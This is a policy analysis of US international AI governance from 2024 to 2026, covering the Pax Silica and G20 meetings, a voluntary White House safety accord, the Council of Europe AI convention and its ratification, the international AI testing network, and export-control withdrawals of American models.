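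Participants in the Brookings discussion that accompanied the briefing doubted whether Pax Silica had enough to offer. The initiative had no public framework or roadmap, and some thought its funding was too small for its ambitions. They also reported that many signatories wanted reassurance that they could keep using American frontier models, because the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. This is a serious problem for a strategy based on exports, because a country that builds its public services on an American model needs to know that Washington will not suddenly cut off access.

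Less than two weeks after the Pax Silica summit, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. Despite the administration's speeches against global AI governance, the United States took part, but only at working level, which allowed it to follow the talks without lending them much prestige.

The governments consulted before the Dialogue ranked help building their own AI capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. Kratsios had been offering governments much the same help in New Delhi. But several Brookings participants saw Geneva as poorer countries' first real chance to influence global AI governance, which a bilateral export deal doesn't give them.

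### The G20 and the disagreement at home

The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026, which let it set the agenda for a forum that includes China and the EU. On 1 and 2 September it hosted a meeting of innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. In *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that officials and executives presented the country as a model and contrasted its light regulation with Europe's. Kratsios credited American progress to "flexible policy frameworks". Before the meeting, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press other members not to set up new bodies to regulate AI. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, told the ministers by video that a "thicket of laws" already covered AI.

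Here the administration was trying to influence other countries' domestic rules through an international meeting. It evidently does not object in principle to shaping AI policy abroad, and in Chapel Hill it asked for a common approach of its own.

Washington was advising foreign ministers against new regulators, but according to Curi it had not yet settled its own rules. Officials were still debating an industry regulator modeled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, and a replacement for Biden's limits on exports of advanced chips and models. The White House had finalized a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release but had not published it.

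Curi also described the Commerce Department, which controls export licensing and the government's AI testing center, as competing for influence with Kratsios's office, which has few powers of its own. Each ran one day of the meeting. Kratsios interviewed Elon Musk and others by video, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a point of having guests in person. Kratsios also raised data centers, which officials had reportedly planned to avoid discussing with midterm elections near and Chinese representatives in the audience.

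Much of this rests on unnamed sources, at least one of whom disputed another's account of why Musk did not travel. A White House spokesperson called the story "fake news", and Kratsios told reporters "We're one team". The rivalry over staging may be trivial, but the unsettled policies matter more to other governments because they cannot copy an unfinished American model.

### An accord with companies

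On 29 September 2026, Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement, at the White House. Earlier that day, Trump had signed an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

Nextgov/FCW covered both in Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The headline and summary present the events as domestic news and mention no other country. The summary highlights Vance's praise for the administration's preference for "working with, instead of regulating," AI companies.

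OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page accord, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump described it as "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but a company that broke it would face no legal penalty under the accord itself. It refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves the government free to act later. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start".

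The signing followed what Basu called the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Earlier that month, Amodei had urged leading companies to slow down, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had also wanted safety measures to catch up (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). On the day of the signing, Trump promised that he would "never stifle" the technology. AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) linked his preference for self-regulation to the aim of outpacing China.

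Vance had by then moved a little from his position in Paris. He still asked why leading AI companies wanted the government to regulate them, as he had asked about incumbents in 2025. But he also called for Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address risks while keeping the United States ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026).

The accord closely resembles the commitments that companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023, and four of its six signatories had also made those. The 2023 commitments became the basis of the G7 code. Trump's accord has no such international counterpart, although his administration's objection to global regulators would not prevent him from offering one to allies.

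### Ceding ground to China

Critics of the policy repeat the Biden administration's original argument that if the United States stays out of international rule-making, China will write the rules. China has tried to use the opportunity. According to an analysis in Just Security, Beijing presents itself as a champion of multilateralism, in direct opposition to American export controls and talk of dominance. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it.

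The administration replies that global bodies give authoritarian governments and their companies a respectable way to shape standards, and that American participation would lend the results more authority. It would rather compete through technology, because it believes countries follow the practices of whoever supplies their systems. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* partly supports the suspicion about authoritarian governments' motives, noting that China champions state control in the name of "sovereignty" while working through multilateral forums.

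China's new organization is weak evidence for the critics so far. Speakers at the Brookings discussion noted that it had few high-level signatories, no Western members and few African ones, and some considered it more for show than a source of clear commitments. The American statement on AI opportunity attracted more countries. But both texts are vague, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of who will shape the rules, and the critics are worried about the UN at least as much as the Chinese organization. The lopsided vote on the scientific panel showed that American opposition no longer stops work at the UN. The Brookings participants agreed that American engagement would make progress more likely in any forum.

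The administration's argument that technology spreads influence faster than diplomacy is stronger, but this may not help the United States. According to the same participants, China has done more to build other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than through diplomatic commitments. Several companies were already turning to those models where American ones were too expensive or hard to get. When the US government blocks model releases at short notice, it gives these companies another reason to switch.

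## What became of the treaty and the testing network

In 2024 the United States went further than a summit declaration by signing the AI convention and becoming the first chair of the institute network. President Trump inherited both commitments. The convention still lacks the ratifications it needs to take effect. The network continues under a different name, with Britain coordinating it.

### What the convention asks of governments

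The treaty text, in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), covers any "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That includes chatbots and programs that score benefit claims. If a welfare agency used a scoring program in a way that could significantly affect claimants' rights, its government would have to make sure somebody documented the system and its use. Where appropriate, claimants would receive this information in enough detail to contest a decision. They would also need an effective way to complain to a competent authority.

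The convention requires governments to adopt measures to identify, monitor and reduce the risks of AI systems. Where appropriate, these include testing a system before its first use and after any significant change. Governments must also try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and not a human. The convention doesn't ban any use of AI, but if a government considers a use incompatible with human rights or democracy, it must assess whether a ban or moratorium is needed.

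Many of these duties are qualified. For example, a party must provide remedies for human rights violations only as far as its other international obligations require them and its legal system allows. A government that has accepted few human rights treaties would therefore have fewer remedies to provide.

The oversight provision is firmer, requiring each party to have at least one independent and impartial body with the powers, expertise and resources to check compliance. These bodies must be functionally independent of the relevant parts of the executive and the legislature, according to eucrim's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary in a European law journal. This would probably be the hardest requirement for any American administration to meet, because Congress might have to create such a body or give an existing one new powers over federal agencies. Each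 party must also report on its measures within two years of joining, and can leave with a little over three months' notice.

### Companies, defense and national security

Governments have looser duties regarding companies. A government can apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks they create. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later. The EU has chosen the first option and will carry it out through its AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Ukraine has chosen the second. The United States made no declaration when it signed, so it would have to make one if it ratified.

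The second option would let the United States ratify without applying the convention's principles directly to companies such as OpenAI or Google, although the country would still have to address the risks from their systems. The convention also lets federal countries reserve the right to have their central governments take on only obligations that fit their constitutional division of powers. If the United States did this, the federal government would have to tell the states about provisions on matters that belong to them and encourage them to act. The convention permits no other reservations.

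Even before the convention opened for signature, the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the draft did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent", as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reported. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, Hoxtell (2025) expected the exemptions for most private-sector activity and for national security to limit the treaty's effectiveness.

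The convention does not cover national defense, such as an army's targeting software. A party also does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, such as an intelligence agency's use of surveillance software, but those activities must still respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions criticized the defense exclusion, according to a note by the American Society of International Law.

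The convention also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It therefore leaves out much of what AI companies do before releasing a model.

These exclusions weakened the treaty but made it easier for the United States to sign. The Biden administration had already left military AI out of its UN resolution. The United States also had no comprehensive federal law regulating companies' use of AI, and it could sign the treaty without promising to pass one.

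### The American signature and Nextgov's headline

Richard Verma, a deputy secretary of state, signed the convention in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The U.S. Department of State (2024) presented it as the first treaty to set a shared baseline for governments to use AI in ways that respect human rights. The department also said the United States had long supported principles in the text such as accountability, privacy and reliability. That support was a good argument for signing, but it suggests the administration did not expect the convention to change American practice much.

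Nextgov/FCW covered the signature in *US joins Council of Europe’s AI and human rights framework* (2024), which the Benton Institute, a nonprofit that follows communications policy, listed in its daily digest for 6 September. "Joins" is too strong, since the United States had signed the treaty but not ratified it.

A trade digest from PubKGroup has a nearly identical headline with a worse mistake, *US Joins Council of EU’s AI and Human Rights Framework*. The Council of Europe has 46 member states, including Britain, Turkey and Ukraine. The Council of the EU is a separate body made up of ministers from the EU's 27 governments. PubKGroup's public page lists no source, but the wording is so close that the digest was almost certainly pointing to Nextgov's article. The mistake was probably PubKGroup's own, since Benton recorded the correct name within days, although Nextgov could have made it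 first and quickly fixed it. The two councils are easy to confuse, partly because the Council of the EU also published the convention's text as one of its own documents.

### Who has ratified

The EU is still the only party. It ratified during a meeting of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). A later Council of Europe leaflet gives the same totals as the Dutch government's list did in late October 2026. The Council of Europe's web page on the convention omits one signatory, Albania, which signed in June 2026.

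Some websites have misreported the convention's status. An August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) announced that the convention had enough ratifications and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. It listed Britain, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified. Britain and Norway have signed but not ratified, and France has done neither.

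France is absent because EU countries take part through the EU. According to eucrim, the subject falls within the EU's exclusive competence, so only the EU will become a party. The Council of Europe's leaflet counts all G7 members among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU.

This makes it harder to reach five ratifications. At least three must come from Council of Europe member states, and none will come from the 27 that belong to the EU. That leaves 19 countries, of which 15 have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Four more ratifications are needed, and at most one can come from outside the Council of Europe, so American ratification could help but could not bring the convention into force unless at least three member states also ratified. Even if four more signatories had ratified in late October 2026, the convention would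 not have taken effect before February 2027.

The United States also cannot stop the others from going ahead. Its absence would matter more for what the convention can achieve, because many of the most advanced AI companies are American.

The Trump administration has left Biden's signature on the convention in place. It is very unlikely to ask the Senate to consent to ratification, given that it voted against even a UN scientific panel. But the Biden administration did not ratify the convention either, and would have struggled to win the necessary two-thirds majority in the Senate. The two administrations disagree sharply about whether the United States should help write binding international law on AI, but the country has so far taken on no obligations under the convention's main provisions.

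### From Seoul to San Francisco

The institute network needed no Senate vote and produced results much faster. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, announced the plan for it on 21 May 2024, as the AI summit in Seoul opened. The plan built on a statement of intent agreed there and on the American institute's existing work with Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the EU. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, she said cooperation would help societies that respect human rights write "the rules of the road on AI".

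The American institute also had a technical reason for wanting partners. In its new strategy, it listed problems it thought were holding back AI safety, including a lack of standard metrics for frontier AI and underdeveloped testing methods. If each government invented its own tests, companies would face conflicting demands and the results would be hard to compare.

The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, which took the chair. Germany and Italy had also been potential members after signing the Seoul statement, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). China was not a founding member. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes the members as "technical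 organisations", and their agenda was accordingly narrow, covering AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models and risk assessment for advanced systems.

The headline figure was more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fraud, impersonation and sexual images of children. The breakdown published by NIST shows that this was a collection of separate pledges:

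| Source | Pledge |
|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia | About $1.4 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropies | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

These add up to about $11.3 million, counting only the first year of the Australian and South Korean money. Over four years, South Korea's pledge is $7.2 million, which would make it the largest. The American contribution was also less specific than the headline suggests. It was for safe and responsible AI in countries that received American aid, with only part of it for research on AI-generated content. The Trump administration closed USAID the following year.

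### The first joint test

Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint testing exercise, completed before the meeting. They tested Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, abilities in several languages and "closed-domain" hallucinations. In these hallucinations, a model adds something that the text it was given does not support, such as an invented figure in a summary.

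The main finding was that small differences in testing method could affect the results, as could techniques for optimizing a model, which often make it cheaper or faster to run. Two institutes could therefore test nominally the same model and report different scores without either making a mistake. A government that relied on another's results without knowing how the other had set up its test might misjudge the model. The exercise also produced suggestions for reducing this problem.

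The test was a pilot for a larger exercise before the Paris summit. It covered three topics but did not directly measure whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. The test is therefore better evidence that governments could work together on methods than that they could jointly assess the most serious dangers.

The Biden administration was committed to international cooperation but wanted to do its most sensitive testing at home. On the same day as the San Francisco launch, it announced a separate domestic taskforce to test models for national security risks such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The American institute led the taskforce, which included the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Security Agency.

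The network's members also agreed that risk assessments should be transparent and reproducible. They did not agree on how much risk is acceptable or what a government should do about a model that exceeds that level.

### The network under Trump

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center was to be the AI industry's main government contact for voluntary testing and concentrate on demonstrable risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to look for security problems in foreign AI systems and guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

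The new instructions changed the center's international role more than its testing. The Biden administration had already given the institute the lead on national security risks, and CAISI has kept testing companies' models. But under Biden, the institute worked with foreign governments partly to get them to adopt common principles, while Lutnick wanted it to protect American companies from some of those governments' rules.

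FedScoop called the center "CAISSI" in October 2026. The extra letter may be a mistake, or the center may have been renamed again under Trump's "super intelligence" order.

The network also dropped "safety" from its name. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator and the United States still a member. The change suited the Trump administration, but Britain had also moved away from the word, renaming its own institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before Lutnick's announcement.

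American membership fits the Trump administration's stated policy reasonably well, because the network measures models without telling governments how to regulate them. The Biden and Trump administrations are therefore closest on joint technical work, though they differ over its purpose. The Biden administration hoped that shared tests would lead to shared rules, while the Trump administration mainly wants reliable tests and wants American methods to become the standard.

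### American models abroad

In June 2026 the US government showed how much it could affect other countries without any agreement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Users around the world lost access until the models returned on 1 July. The second Pax Silica summit took place during this period, which helps explain why its participants wanted reassurance about American models, with India seeking assurances of access.

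Neither the convention nor the network would have helped India much. India has not signed the convention, which in any case gives no one a right to use another country's AI and exempts national security measures. India was also not a founding member of the network, which has no authority over whether a government allows a model's release.

Supporters of the Biden administration's approach could still cite the episode as a reason to agree on procedures in advance. If governments shared test results and had a common idea of what makes a model dangerous, they could at least judge whether a withdrawal was reasonable, and they might get some warning. But Biden's officials could hardly object to export controls as such, since they had relied on them too.

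The Trump administration could answer that a government needs to act quickly when it thinks a model threatens its security, and that consulting ten or thirty others would take too long. It would rather settle allies' concerns directly with each of them. This is a reasonable defense of the government's power to withdraw a model, but it gives foreign customers little reason to depend on one. It is also hard to reconcile with Kratsios's idea of AI sovereignty, which included owning the technology. A country that uses an American model through the company's servers does not own it, and foreign customers lost access to these two models for almost three weeks in June.
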